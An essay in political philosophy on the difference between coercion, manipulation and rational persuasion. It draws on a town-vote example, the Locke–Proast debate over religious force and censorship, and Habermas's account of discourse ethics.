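# Persuasion and coercion in public reasoning: what makes agreement free

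## Ways of changing a mind, from force to argument

People who live under common rules seldom start out agreeing on what those rules should be. Some change their minds, while others go along without doing so. Philosophers and political theorists place the ways of getting others to agree or comply on a rough scale from coercion to rational persuasion. Coercion means getting someone to act by force, or by a threat that makes the alternatives much worse. Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind by offering reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. Trickery, pressure and appeals to feeling lie somewhere between. People who study persuasion and coercion ask which of these methods leave agreement free, and why that should matter if the decision comes out the same.

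The contrast between force and argument appears in the opening scene of Plato's *Republic* (in Paul Shorey's English edition, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930). Socrates and Glaucon are walking home from a festival at the Peiraeus, the port of Athens, when Polemarchus and a group of friends catch up with them. Polemarchus points out how many they are and says Socrates must prove the better man or stay. Socrates asks whether he might instead persuade them to let him go. Polemarchus replies, "could you persuade us [...] if we refused to listen?" Glaucon concedes that nobody could. Another of the party then mentions a torch race on horseback that evening, Polemarchus adds a night festival and good talk after dinner, and Socrates stays. He has met a joking threat, a refusal to hear reasons and an attractive invitation, and it is hard to say which of these led him to stay.

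A plainer case keeps these things apart. A town is about to vote, by show of hands, on closing its main street to cars. A shopkeeper on the street opposes the closure because she thinks her customers drive. On the night she votes for it. Her change of vote could have come about in six ways:

- A supporter of the closure told her he would smash her window if she voted against it.
- He paid her a month's takings to vote for it.
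- He showed her a trade survey that he had made up.
- He came to her counter every day for weeks, until she would have agreed to anything to be rid of him.
- A neighbour told her how a van had knocked down his daughter outside the shop.
- The supporter gave her real sales figures from a similar town, before and after a closure, and she checked them.

The count of hands is the same each time.

### Compliance and assent

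Assenting means accepting a claim as true or a norm as right, while complying means only acting as required. The shopkeeper who fears for her window complies, and the one who took the money and the one who wanted some peace probably do too. In a secret ballot, the threatened shopkeeper would vote against the closure, while the one who checked the figures would still vote for it.

John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that social intolerance "roots out no opinions, but induces men to disguise them" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*). If people in a town face enough disapproval for opposing the closure, the town meeting may be unanimous, and onlookers can easily mistake that for persuasion even though as many people oppose the closure as before.

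A person can also accept an argument without acting on it, as when a smoker grants every argument against smoking but keeps smoking. Burnell and Reeve (1984), in *Persuasion as a Political Concept*, distinguish getting someone to accept reasons as good from getting her to act on them. The shopkeeper might come to think the closure right but vote against it because she cannot afford one bad season. On Burnell and Reeve's account, the supporter has still persuaded her. According to Kiener, in *Coercion*, most theorists hold that coercion, by contrast, fails if the person does not do what is demanded. Many add that she must do it because of the threat, so a robber has not coerced a victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity. A minority reply that coercion is a technique, which someone can use without success.

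The threatened shopkeeper still has a choice, because a threat works through her will. If the supporter instead locked her in her storeroom on the night of the vote, he would be using what Kiener calls physical coercion, and she would not act at all. Thomas Aquinas denied that fear of violence makes an act involuntary, and Thomas Hobbes later even held that promises made out of fear are valid. But her vote under threat has no connection with what she thinks about the street.

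Agreement alone does not show whether it was given freely. A shopkeeper who believes an invented survey agrees as sincerely as one who has read real figures, and the two would vote the same way in a secret ballot. If only one of them agrees freely, the difference must lie in how each came to agree.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

Most people would say that the brick coerces the shopkeeper and the money does not, but philosophers have found it hard to explain why. The modern discussion starts from a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, whose conditions for coercion the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in simplified form. Under these conditions, the supporter coerces the shopkeeper if he wants to keep her from voting no and tells her that, if she does, he will bring about a consequence that makes that choice less attractive to her than not voting no. She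 must also believe him and not vote no, partly to make that consequence less likely.

These conditions do not yet distinguish the threat with the brick from the offer of money. Both proposals have the form "I will bring about C if and only if you do A", since the man with the money is also telling her that she won't get the payment if she votes no. Even the same words can make either a threat or an offer, as when "Your money or your life" is robbery in an alley but may be an offer from a company selling a life-saving drug.

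The usual test compares the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, which is how things would have gone for her without the proposal. If she defies the man with the brick, he breaks her window, which leaves her below the baseline, so he has made a threat. If she turns down the money, she is where she was, so the payment was an offer. A combined proposal, with money for a yes and a brick for a no, counts as a threat because its worse outcome is below the baseline.

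Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer then depends on the baseline. Nozick described it as the "normal or natural or expected" course of events, and "expected" can refer to what one predicts or to what one may rightly demand. In his example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings and no slavery. Nozick proposed using whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the owner's proposal is a threat.

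The solution gives the right answer there, but a less extreme case is open to dispute. Suppose the shopkeeper's landlord has renewed her lease every year, though he has no duty to. He now says he will renew it only if she votes for the closure. She could have predicted a renewal and would prefer it, so on Nozick's rule he threatens her. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion became the standard work, would ask whether the landlord proposes to leave her worse off than she *ought* to be, which usually means whether he proposes to violate her rights. If she has no right to a new lease, he proposes no such violation. Yet Kiener reports that some philosophers who share Wertheimer's moral approach also object to proposals that tie a lawful act to an unrelated demand, as blackmailers do, so they could still condemn the landlord.

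Each baseline handles some cases badly. Prediction alone does badly with prices. As the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) explains, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises prices leaves his customers worse off than before but has still only made a poorer offer. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide every case, but people would prefer to keep their wages without working and their electricity without paying, so on his view a warning that they will lose either would count as a coercive threat. Wertheimer avoids this problem and sensibly adds that the victim must have no reasonable choice except to give in, but his account has difficulty with lawful force. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce, however justified the threat, and so does a town that fines drivers on a closed street. How law can justify that kind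 of coercion is a separate question, and it is easier to ask if we don't settle it in the definition of coercion.

A few philosophers think that offers can coerce too. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, David Zimmerman argued that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, and he wanted a definition of coercion that did not assume it was wrong. An offer to employ a destitute islander for very low pay makes her better off, but Zimmerman would call it coercive if the employer had also stopped her from building a boat. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the disagreement may be largely verbal, since the interference with her boat-building seems to be what coerces her. That seems right for the shopkeeper too. If the man offering her a month's takings had first frightened her customers away, she would object mainly to his frightening them.

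### Influence on options and influence on judgement

When it comes to assent, the threat of a brick and the offer of money are more alike than the argument over baselines suggests. Both change what will happen to the shopkeeper depending on how she votes, but neither gives her any reason to think the street would be better without cars.

Burnell and Reeve describe a persuader as someone who shows another person reasons, or the consequences of the alternatives she faces, without deliberately attaching those consequences himself through threats, offers or inducements. A friend who warns a smoker about disease is persuading, because he is reporting a consequence. If he says he will end the friendship unless the smoking stops, he is creating a consequence, and so is bargaining rather than persuading. A thirsty man who says he will die without water is still persuading, even though the consequence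 concerns him, because he would not be dying on purpose.

In politics, persuasion and coercion are often hard to tell apart. Burnell and Reeve imagine a minister who says that a pay rise in a nationalised industry will lead to redundancies. He can call this a forecast, but the workers can call it a threat, because the jobs will go only if the government refuses to raise its subsidy, which it is free to raise. Similarly, a mayor who told the shopkeeper that the street would decay if it stayed open to cars might be predicting the decay or threatening to withhold repairs. Coercion can also involve persuasion. The man with the brick may have to persuade the shopkeeper that he means his threat, and he may offer strong evidence that he does.

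The invented survey does aim at her judgement, so aiming at judgement is not enough. Burnell and Reeve add a condition of good faith: the persuader must regard his reasons as good ones for someone in her position, and must in principle be willing to share his doubts. They compare a friend who misremembers the figures on smoking with a friend who distorts them out of concern. The smoker ends up with the same false belief either way, but only the second friend has manipulated him. One objection is that good faith is a fact about the speaker that the shopkeeper cannot see. Burnell and Reeve admit the difficulty, but reply that people do care about good faith and react quite differently to discovering a lie than to discovering a slip.

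Nagging fits neither heading well. It slightly changes the shopkeeper's options by making refusal unpleasant, and it may also wear down her willingness to think the matter through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes it, with guilt trips and exaggeration, among the tactics commonly called manipulation. The term refers to influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. The neighbour's story may or may not count as persuasion. If it only upsets the shopkeeper, Burnell and Reeve would say that it has influenced her without persuading her. But the story also contains a fact about the danger outside her door, so it could both upset and inform her.

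### Why prefer free assent?

One reason is respect for the person. Burnell and Reeve argue that when someone persuades the shopkeeper, the decision and the responsibility for it remain her own. The liar has taken part of both. He has used her reasoning as a means of getting the vote he wanted, even if the closure turns out to be a good idea.

Persuasion by evidence is also more likely than force to lead people to the truth. A brick works equally well for good proposals and bad ones, so a vote won with it doesn't show whether the proposal is good for the street. If the supporter gives the voter evidence she can examine, she has a chance to find the mistake, and she may know things he does not, such as when her deliveries come. If she only complies, the town doesn't learn what she knows. An honest speaker with wrong figures can still win free assent to a falsehood, but his listeners can correct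 him, and Burnell and Reeve require a persuader to accept that his own position could change.

Free assent also affects whether a collective decision is legitimate, that is, whether those who lose a vote have reason to accept the result. Suppose a town votes to close a street to cars. The closure will bind people who voted against it. They can at least regard it as the town's own decision if their neighbours voted according to their considered opinions, but not if a man with a brick threatened the voters, because the count then measures only how many people he could frighten. Legitimacy in this sense does not require unanimity, and the town may still have to fine people who drive down the street anyway.

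These reasons usually apply together, but not always. A lie that leads the shopkeeper to a correct conclusion disrespects her but does not make her vote less accurate. With the payment, nobody has deceived her, she is free to refuse, and she has more options than before. As a private bargain, it might show her no disrespect. It is still a bad way to decide about a street, because the other residents are relying on her vote to express a view about the street.

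### Persuasion and power

Some theorists doubt that persuasion can be separated from power this neatly. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power, roughly, as getting someone to do what he would not otherwise have done. By that definition, the supporter with the honest sales figures has exercised power. Burnell and Reeve found that the literature was divided. Felix Oppenheim counted persuasion as a form of power, William Connolly did not, and Steven Lukes said that it both was and was not.

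The doubt does not depend on a definition. Reasons carry more weight when they come from some people than from others, and the shopkeeper will probably believe figures from the mayor sooner than the same figures from a stranger. Anyone applying pressure also has a motive to call it "persuasion", because the word is flattering, and if the test is good faith, outsiders will find it hard to prove otherwise. Burnell and Reeve are themselves wary of the concept, which theorists readily praise but seldom analyse.

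Even so, giving reasons differs from making threats. The shopkeeper can answer sales figures with better figures, and may change the supporter's mind, but a brick gives her no claim to refute. Power may bias an exchange of reasons without turning the reasons into threats.

Polemarchus raised the harder problem, which is that argument cannot persuade people who refuse to listen. Socrates could not argue him into listening, and Polemarchus was able to refuse because his group was larger. At the town meeting, too, someone decides who speaks, for how long and on which proposal before anyone can argue about the street.

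## What force can and cannot do to belief

When people refuse to listen, a stronger party may consider forcing them to. Christian writers argued for centuries over whether rulers could rightly do this for the good of their subjects' souls. In the best-known exchange, from 1689 to 1704, the English philosopher John Locke attacked religious force and Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, defended a mild form of it. Both accepted that a threat cannot by itself make anyone believe something, but they disagreed over whether it can help bring a belief about.

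### Augustine and "compel them to come in"

In Locke's day, both Protestant and Catholic defenders of religious force relied on a parable in Luke's gospel in which a householder tells his servants to "compel them to come in". Goldie (2010) notes in *Locke on Religious Toleration* that they took their reading from Augustine, who had applied the householder's order to the church.

In *Letter 93*, Augustine defended imperial laws that fined and exiled Donatists, members of a rival church in North Africa. He wrote it in 408 to Vincentius, who led a small group that had split from the Donatists. Augustine had once thought that Christians should "fight only by arguments", because force would fill the church with people pretending to be Catholics. His colleagues changed his mind by pointing to whole towns, including his own, that had turned Catholic out of fear and now seemed sincere.

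Augustine explained these conversions in several ways. Some Donatists already believed the Catholic case but were afraid of offending their own party. Others remained Donatists out of habit, or because they had never looked into the matter, or because they had heard false rumours about what Catholics put on the altar. For the first group, the law changed no beliefs and only outweighed their fear of offending their party. Those who had never looked into the matter examined the evidence because they feared losing property, and were persuaded by it. Augustine insisted that instruction had to accompany the fear, since frightening people without teaching them might look like "inexcusable tyranny".

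Augustine's evidence that the converts were sincere is weaker than he thought. They praised the laws while the laws were still in force, so anyone pretending had good reason to praise them too. A town's lasting hatred of its former church is better evidence, but some of that hatred could have come from children who grew up hearing only Catholic sermons. Augustine also held that compulsion should be judged by whether it leads to something good or bad, but a ruler can apply that test only if he already knows which church is right.

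### Locke's argument from belief

Locke wrote his letter on toleration in Latin in 1685, in Holland, just after Louis XIV had revoked the edict that gave French Protestants a measure of toleration. It came out in Latin and English in 1689, and Goldie's modern edition, Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration and Other Writings* (2010), reprints the English version. Its argument about belief runs as follows, with the second step left for the reader to supply:

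1. A ruler's special power consists only of outward force, that is, of laws that carry penalties.
2. Penalties work on the will, by giving people reasons to act differently.
3. Belief does not answer to the will. Only "Light and Evidence" can change an opinion.
4. Saving religion requires sincere belief. Someone who worships in a way he thinks displeases God only adds hypocrisy to his other sins.
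5. So force cannot bring anyone to saving religion, and rulers have no business using it for that purpose.

The third step is plausible if it concerns direct control. Suppose someone offers the shopkeeper a year's takings to believe by noon that the main street is a canal. She has good reason to want the belief, and she can say she has it, but she cannot acquire it by deciding to. A threat would not change that, which is why the man with the brick could get her vote without getting her agreement. She can still influence her beliefs indirectly by deciding which newspaper to read, whose advice to ask and how long to think, and a threat can affect all of those decisions.

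Locke wrote that "it is one thing to perswade, another to command". He thought a magistrate may teach and argue about religion like anyone else, but he objected to the use of penalties.

The fourth step limits the argument to religions that put belief first. In *Orthodoxy, Orthopraxy, and Locke's Arguments for Toleration*, Ferg and Hall (2022) point out that almost every world religion except Christianity puts correct practice first, and a ruler can in principle compel a practice as he compels obedience to any other law. They think practices resist force more than one might expect, but Locke would need a different argument to show this.

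### Proast's reply

In *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690), Proast accepted nearly all of this. He agreed that religion can save only those who believe it and that force is no substitute for reasons. But he thought force could work "indirectly and at a distance", by bringing people to consider reasons they would otherwise ignore.

Proast supported this with an account of how people acquire their religion. Most take it from their upbringing, from people they admire or from worldly interest. They keep it as they chose it, without reasons, and grow fond of it because it is theirs, as parents dote on their children. If they study the controversy, they read only their own side, which makes them more certain. Entreaties do not persuade such people, and Proast saw no human remedy except to lay "Thorns and Briars" in their path, so that discomfort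 would make them stop and ask whether they had taken the wrong road.

Proast named no particular penalty, but a fine for missing church shows how force was supposed to work. Imagine a weaver who stays away from the parish church because his parents did, and has never heard a sermon there. The parish begins to fine him a shilling for each Sunday he misses. The fine gives him no evidence about God, but it gives him a reason to ask whether his objection is worth a shilling a week. He decides to go, listens to the sermon and talks to the parson afterwards. If the parson has good arguments, they may convince him in the same way they would convince anyone else. Proast saw no reason why God should value such a belief less because a fine had started the weaver thinking.

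Locke's fifth step does not follow from the first four, even if all four are true of the weaver. Those four show that force cannot produce belief without evidence, but force might still bring someone to the evidence.

The case also shows where Proast's scheme goes wrong. Suppose the weaver listens carefully for a year and remains unconvinced. He has done everything Proast wanted of him, but if he stays at home he must keep paying, because the parish fines absence, not thoughtlessness. His neighbour, who has gone to church every week since childhood without giving it a thought, pays nothing. A parish could fine thoughtlessness only if it could detect it.

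Proast ruled out burning, maiming and confiscation, arguing that they usually backfire because victims and onlookers come to hate any religion imposed by such means. He wanted only enough force to make people of ordinary good sense weigh the question, but he declined to say how much that was. He also admitted that anyone who refused to submit to a lesser penalty could face the sword, so a weaver who refused on principle to pay a one-shilling fine might face it too.

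### Controlling the evidence

Almost three hundred years later, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron revived Proast's objection in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution* (1988). He asked whether Locke's case could dissuade anyone from persecution today, and judged it "inadequate and unconvincing". On his reading, Locke's main charge against persecutors is that they are irrational, because they use force to change beliefs and force cannot do that. That charge fails if force can change beliefs indirectly.

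A ruler who controls the evidence that reaches people can indirectly control what they believe, as Ferg and Hall summarise the objection. He can ban one side's books, silence its preachers and make attendance at the other side's lessons compulsory. Printing, preaching and attending are actions, so penalties can control them even if people cannot believe at will. A reader need not feel threatened, because he forms his opinion sincerely from the books he can find and may never learn that there were others.

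Ferg and Hall attribute this argument to Proast as well as to Waldron, but fining the weaver differs in an important way from censoring his books. Proast complained that people would not examine both sides impartially, and he meant his penalties to make them do it, whereas a censor makes impartial examination impossible. Censorship is the better example of how much force can do to belief, and Proast's own reasons for using force count against censorship.

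Some of Locke's defenders have tried to save his argument by narrowing it. Ferg and Hall report Eric Mack's suggestion that a state might coerce belief in general but not the kind that salvation requires, since the believer might be moved by the incentive rather than the doctrine. This narrower argument holds for someone who talks himself into a creed to escape a fine. It is weaker for the weaver, who listened because of the fine but may have been convinced for other reasons. It hardly applies to the censor, since a reader who never sees the banned book has no incentive to believe anything in particular.

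### Locke's other replies

*Toleration and Relativism* (1997) lists four letters by Locke on toleration, the last unfinished, and three by Proast. In his first reply to Proast, *A Second Letter Concerning Toleration* (1690), Locke granted that force might do some good "indirectly and at a distance", which he took to mean "by accident", but denied that this gave a ruler the right to use it. Running a man through with a sword, he argued, has been known to save his life by opening a hidden abscess, but that does not make it justifiable surgery. He added that if accidental benefits were enough, the King of France could defend sending Protestants to the galleys, since some of them had no doubt become more serious about religion there.

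Proast could answer that he was relying on more than accidents, because he thought moderate penalties would ordinarily get people to reflect. Locke responded that one must weigh everything force is likely to do, including the harm, and he used Proast's own remarks on cruelty against him. If savage punishments drive people away from a religion, mild ones may too, because people resent any punishment when they have done nothing wrong. Locke held that it is not a fault to stay out of a church whose doctrine one believes to be false, so even a one-shilling fine is too much. This is a strong moral argument but a less secure prediction, since people might resent a small fine and still go to hear the sermon, and neither man could measure which effect was larger.

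Locke's letter of 1689 already contained two further replies that do not depend on force being ineffective. One is that rulers disagree about which religion is true. "Every prince is orthodox to himself", Locke wrote, so if rulers were generally permitted to promote the truth by force, they would promote Protestantism in England, Catholicism in France and Islam in Turkey. Even if force could change minds, it would lead most of the world into error, and people would owe their salvation to their place of birth. Goldie calls this the "Alpine argument", because the official truth changes as one crosses the Alps.

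Proast replied that he was giving rulers power to promote only the true religion. He added that a mistaken ruler who used this power would do little harm, since his subjects would examine the question, discover that he was wrong and know the truth better than before, while suffering some "tolerable Inconveniences". This is a fair answer as long as the ruler only imposes fines, because his subjects can still find the arguments against him. It fails once he controls the books and the pulpits, since they then have much less chance of discovering his mistake. Such control does the most damage to Locke's argument about belief, but it also strengthens his argument about mistaken rulers, because who uses force matters more when force is more effective.

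The other reply concerns consent. Locke held that government gets its powers from the people, and that nobody could hand over the choice of his own faith, because nobody can believe on another person's orders. Goldie reads this as an argument about rational agreement, since it would make no sense to authorise a government to enforce a path to heaven that one's conscience might later find abhorrent. Proast answered that people who know how prejudiced they are have good reason to want someone to make them think. He had a point, since a man about to make a large purchase might well ask a friend to stop him signing until he has heard the case against it. But he would be agreeing to a delay and a hearing, not to a weekly penalty until he came round to his friend's opinion, or to his friend hiding the unfavourable reports.

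### How much rested on the argument from belief?

Locke complained that Proast had treated the argument that force is ineffective as though the whole case for toleration depended on it. If rulers have no authority over religion, or are as likely to be wrong as anyone else, toleration follows even if force can change minds. Several recent scholars side with Locke. Goldie regards the separation of church and state as the main argument of the first letter and the ineffectiveness of force as a second one. In *Locke, Rationality and Persecution*, Tate (2010) argues that Waldron misreads Locke, and in particular that Locke did not defend toleration by identifying with the persecutors' interests.

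Stanton (2006) argues in *Locke and the Politics and Theology of Toleration* that Locke and his opponents all took it for granted that persecution was not sufficient to produce true or sincere belief. Many of those opponents still thought it was necessary, because the Fall had left human beings unable to find their way to God without direction from church and state. On Stanton's account, Locke's main aim was to deny this. Locke thought people had the natural ability to discover what God wanted of them, and that magistrates and clergy had no better access to revealed truth than anyone else.

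Stanton's reading explains the quarrel with Proast well, because Proast's case depends on a low opinion of how people reason when left alone. But it also makes the disagreement harder to settle, since the lazy and partisan thinking Proast describes is easy to recognise, and Locke saw it in people too. Even if Stanton is right about what Locke cared about most, Waldron's objection still holds against anyone who relies only on the argument from belief.

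Locke did not object to every use of force that might indirectly affect what people believe. Proast had quoted scripture to show that whoever seeks salvation properly will find it. Locke answered in the *Second Letter* that, according to the same passages, the proper way to seek it is to live a good life, so magistrates who wanted to help should use their penalties against vice. He was partly making a debating point, but he also called such punishments "practicable, just, and useful".

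### Judging the conditions of assent

Locke was right that threats cannot replace evidence, but they can change which evidence people see, as Proast rightly argued. Together these points make it harder to tell whether someone has agreed freely. Suppose the town council bans leaflets that oppose closing the main street. A shopkeeper reads the leaflets that are left, thinks it over and decides that the closure is a good idea. Nobody has threatened her, and she would vote the same way in a secret ballot. Her assent seems free if we look only at the moment she decides, but the council has used force on the printers to keep her from seeing reasons that might have changed her vote.

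The council could instead require every voter to attend one evening where both sides speak. This is also coercion, and some residents may reasonably resent it, but it gives the shopkeeper more to examine and leaves her free to reject all of it. Proast's fine might have been defensible for similar reasons if it had stopped once the weaver had listened, and if the parish had also sent its own churchgoers to hear the dissenters.

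A workable test of free assent is whether the person can still come across the reasons against her view and act on them without penalty, which is also part of what Mill wanted from free discussion. Requiring that nobody has shaped the conditions behind her assent would be too strict. As Proast observed, people get most of their opinions from parents, teachers and neighbours, so hardly anyone would believe anything freely. The shopkeeper who inherited her opinion of the street from her father may pass the more workable test, but the one whose council banned the leaflets does not, even if she has thought about the question for longer.

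## How an argument earns free assent: Habermas's account

Even when a person has access to every reason on both sides, it is puzzling how a reason can change her mind without forcing her. Suppose a shopkeeper believes that closing the main street will ruin her. If she checks contrary sales figures from another town and finds nothing wrong with them, she can't just decide to keep her belief. The German philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) called what moves her the "unforced force of the better argument". He explains how this force can leave her free by starting with what people commit themselves to whenever they say something seriously.

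### What a speaker vouches for

Suppose a man who lives near the shop says to the shopkeeper, "Please have your deliveries come before eight, because children walk past here after that on their way to school." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, every such utterance implicitly makes three claims, to truth, rightness and sincerity, which Habermas calls validity claims. The neighbour claims that children really do walk past after eight. He claims that it is right to ask this of her, since traders should put up with some trouble to keep children safe. He also claims that he is asking because he worries about the children. By speaking seriously, he guarantees that he could defend these claims if she asked him to.

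She can refuse him on any of these grounds. She might say that the children take the canal path, which disputes the truth of what he said. She might grant that they pass her door but ask why her shop should bear the burden when the council could pay for a warden, which disputes the rightness of the request. Or she might say that he wants the loading bay for his own car, which disputes his sincerity. If she agrees instead, she accepts all three claims together, and her agreement counts because she could have refused. Habermas (1988) wrote in *Morality and Ethical Life* that consent is "merely factual" without the freedom to say yes or no.

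Critics have asked why there are exactly three claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Andreas Dorschel's objection that a hearer may reject an utterance for its volume or style, as the shopkeeper might if the neighbour had shouted his request through her letterbox. The number of claims matters less than Habermas's view that understanding an utterance means knowing what would make it acceptable. The shopkeeper can understand the request and still think it outrageous. Joseph Heath argues that she could even understand a claim about what is right without knowing how anyone would justify it. This is a serious difficulty for Habermas's theory of meaning, but it weakens less the more modest point that someone who makes a serious claim owes reasons to a person who doubts it.

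Usually nobody asks for the reasons, and the shopkeeper nods and telephones her wholesaler. If she objects, they can drop the subject, one of them can try pressure, or they can set the deliveries aside and examine the claim she disputes. Habermas calls this last option "discourse". The participants treat the disputed claim as a hypothesis and exchange reasons until they can restore their agreement or replace it. They could check the claim about the children by standing on the corner for a week. To settle whether the request is fair, they would have to discuss what traders and parents owe each other. The man's sincerity is harder to argue about, because any further assurance comes from the person whose word is in doubt. She may learn more from his conduct, such as where he parks.

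### Talking to agree and talking to win

In what Habermas calls communicative action, people coordinate what they do by reaching an understanding that each of them could question. In strategic action, a person treats others as means or obstacles to his own success. Habermas drew an earlier form of this contrast in the late 1960s, between "work" and "interaction". He later rebuilt it on the theory of speech acts, which the philosopher J. L. Austin had founded. Austin distinguished what someone does in saying something, such as asking or promising, from what he brings about by saying it, such as alarming the listener.

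Habermas once defined communicative action as talk in which people pursue only the first kind of aim. That was too strict, because nearly everyone who speaks also wants something to happen. On Habermas's better definition, the neighbour can want the vans gone by eight and still act communicatively, as long as he seeks an understanding "without reservation" and gets the vans moved through it.

The man who threatened to break the shopkeeper's window and the man who offered her a month's takings both acted strategically in the open, since neither pretended to be discussing traffic.

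A neighbour who talks about the children when he wants the loading bay is secretly acting strategically. He uses language in the ordinary way and lets his listener believe that he is seeking an understanding. Habermas held that a speaker can always make the aims of ordinary requests and promises plain, which suggests a way to tell an honest request from a strategic one. An honest neighbour could add, "I'm asking you this for the children's sake," without undermining his request, but the dishonest one would ruin his by adding, "I only mention the children because I want your parking space."

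Habermas concluded from cases like this that communicative action is the basic form of action and that strategic uses of language are "parasitic" on it. The lie about the children works only because the shopkeeper takes it for an honest claim, and she would not if people generally lied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most commentators think he failed to prove the general thesis. One fault is that he redefined Austin's terms to fit his own distinction before the argument began. Uwe Steinhoff holds that the dependence runs the other way, while Heath thinks Habermas was right for reasons he did not give. The example shows that deception depends on a background of honest speech, but not that every kind of strategic action does, since a man who locks the shopkeeper in her storeroom does not need to speak.

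Habermas also tended to describe strategic actors as selfish, and several critics have objected. A fundraiser who tells whatever story brings in the most money for a children's hospital acts strategically, but for the sake of other people. Whether a donor assents freely depends less on the fundraiser's motives than on how he treats her answer. If she doubts the story, he treats her as someone who might be right only if he looks into her doubt instead of simply trying another story.

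### The rules of discourse

Once people start arguing, Habermas thinks, they are engaged in a practice with rules. Some are rules of logic, such as not contradicting oneself. Others govern how speakers behave: they should assert only what they believe, and when someone asks for their reasons they should give them or explain why they won't. A further group protects the argument from everything except reasons. Habermas took a sample of these from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

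- Anyone who can speak and act may take part.
- Anyone may question any assertion.
- Anyone may introduce any assertion.
- Anyone may express attitudes, desires and needs.
- Nobody may use coercion, inside the discussion or outside it, to stop a speaker from exercising these rights.

At the town meeting, the right to question lets the shopkeeper ask who carried out the trade survey. The right to introduce assertions lets her propose a warden, even if the chair has put only the closure on the agenda. She may also say that she is afraid of losing the shop, although that is not a claim about traffic. The people who shout her down coerce her from inside the discussion, and her landlord does so from outside if he lets his tenants know beforehand that he will remember who spoke against the closure.

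A discussion that kept all these rules would be what Habermas called an ideal speech situation, in which everyone may speak and question and only the better argument decides. The reference article *Discourse Ethics* quotes a 1989 essay in which he asks whether people could accept a norm in a way that is "rationally motivated and hence uncoerced". Most of his answer to the puzzle about force is in the word "hence". If the shopkeeper assents only because of a reason, nobody else controls her assent, and she can withdraw it when she finds a better reason. Habermas therefore requires more than that she could have come across the case against her view. A woman who inherited her opinion of the street from her father may never have been threatened, but so far no argument has persuaded her either.

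Reasons also move people only weakly in that agreement reached in discussion does not lead directly to action, as Habermas (1998) concedes in *Communicative Ethics*. Someone who sees what she ought to do has no good reason to think otherwise, but she may still act on other motives, like a smoker who accepts every argument for quitting and keeps smoking.

Habermas allows no judge outside the discussion to decide which argument is better, because people can dispute what counts as a good reason just as they dispute anything else. He relies instead on how they conduct the argument, and says that results reached properly enjoy a "presumption of validity". But he adds that a statement may be false however well people have justified it. If the whole town agrees that the children pass after eight, but the children actually take the canal path, the town is mistaken.

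Habermas gives agreement a larger role in the case of norms. He thinks that when everyone concerned accepts a norm for good reasons, their acceptance helps to make it valid, and he does not believe in a moral order independent of us that norms must match. A critic may reply that a town could freely agree on a rule that wrongs somebody. Habermas can answer that the person wronged is among those concerned and must have been able to say no. This is a good answer if she took part in the discussion and understood what the rule would do to her.

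### What makes a norm valid

Habermas states his view of norms in two principles. In the discourse principle, (D), a "practical discourse" is a discussion about how people ought to act:

**(D)** A norm can claim to be valid only if all those concerned accept it, or could accept it, when they take part in a practical discourse.

This sets a condition but gives no method for applying it. He supplies one in the universalization principle, (U), here in its later form:

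**(U)** A norm is valid when everyone concerned could jointly and without coercion accept the consequences and side effects it would foreseeably have for each individual's interests and values if people generally followed it.

Suppose the neighbour's request becomes a rule that nobody may drive a van down the main street while children are walking to school. To apply (U), the people concerned work out what would happen if everyone obeyed it. The children would be safer. The grocer would have to take his deliveries at six, and the vans unloading under their windows would wake the tenants upstairs, although nobody had meant to disturb them. The florist's flowers do not leave the wholesale market until half past seven, so she would open every morning with an empty shop. Each person has to consider these results from the others' positions as well as their own.

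The florist cannot accept the rule, and when the others consider her position, they find they cannot reasonably ask her to, so it fails as it stands. Somebody suggests that the vans stop at the end of the street and the traders fetch their goods by trolley. The tenants can then sleep and the florist can open on time. The grocer complains but admits that the trouble is small. This version passes if they can all accept it for reasons that take account of everyone. Under Habermas's 1983 wording, they must also prefer its consequences to those of the alternatives they know about, so a parent could still ask them to compare it with hiring a warden.

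Refusal alone would not defeat the rule. A driver who objects only because he likes the short cut has to say why his convenience should count for more than the children's safety. Bought agreement does not support the rule either. Habermas distinguishes acceptance based on shared reasons from a contract that each party signs for their own advantage. If the florist had accepted the original ban in return for lower rent, she would have made such a contract, and the ban would be no fairer to florists than before.

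A timetable for vans is a modest example. Habermas had in mind norms such as those that express human rights, while a timetable mixes moral questions with practical ones. He later treated law separately.

(U) descends from Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will as laws for everyone. A person can apply that test alone. Habermas thought Kant too readily assumed that each of us can imagine everyone else's situation. The neighbour might sincerely have imagined himself as a florist and still not have known when flowers leave the market. Thomas McCarthy, in his introduction to Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), writes that arguments inside one person's head are "no substitute for real discourse". In a real discussion, the florist can speak for herself and may change her mind about what she needs after hearing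 the tenants.

The contrast with Kant is less sharp than Habermas wanted. No actual meeting can include everyone whom a norm affects, because some of them are infants and others have not been born, so Habermas lets participants speak on behalf of people who are absent. But if two people can stand in for everyone else, their advantage over Kant's solitary thinker is only one of degree. Each can correct the other and may know things the other does not. The philosopher Christopher McMahon also objects that if only a joint judgement by everyone can make a norm valid, nobody has any basis for judging it until the rest have spoken.

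### Why arguing already commits people to the rules

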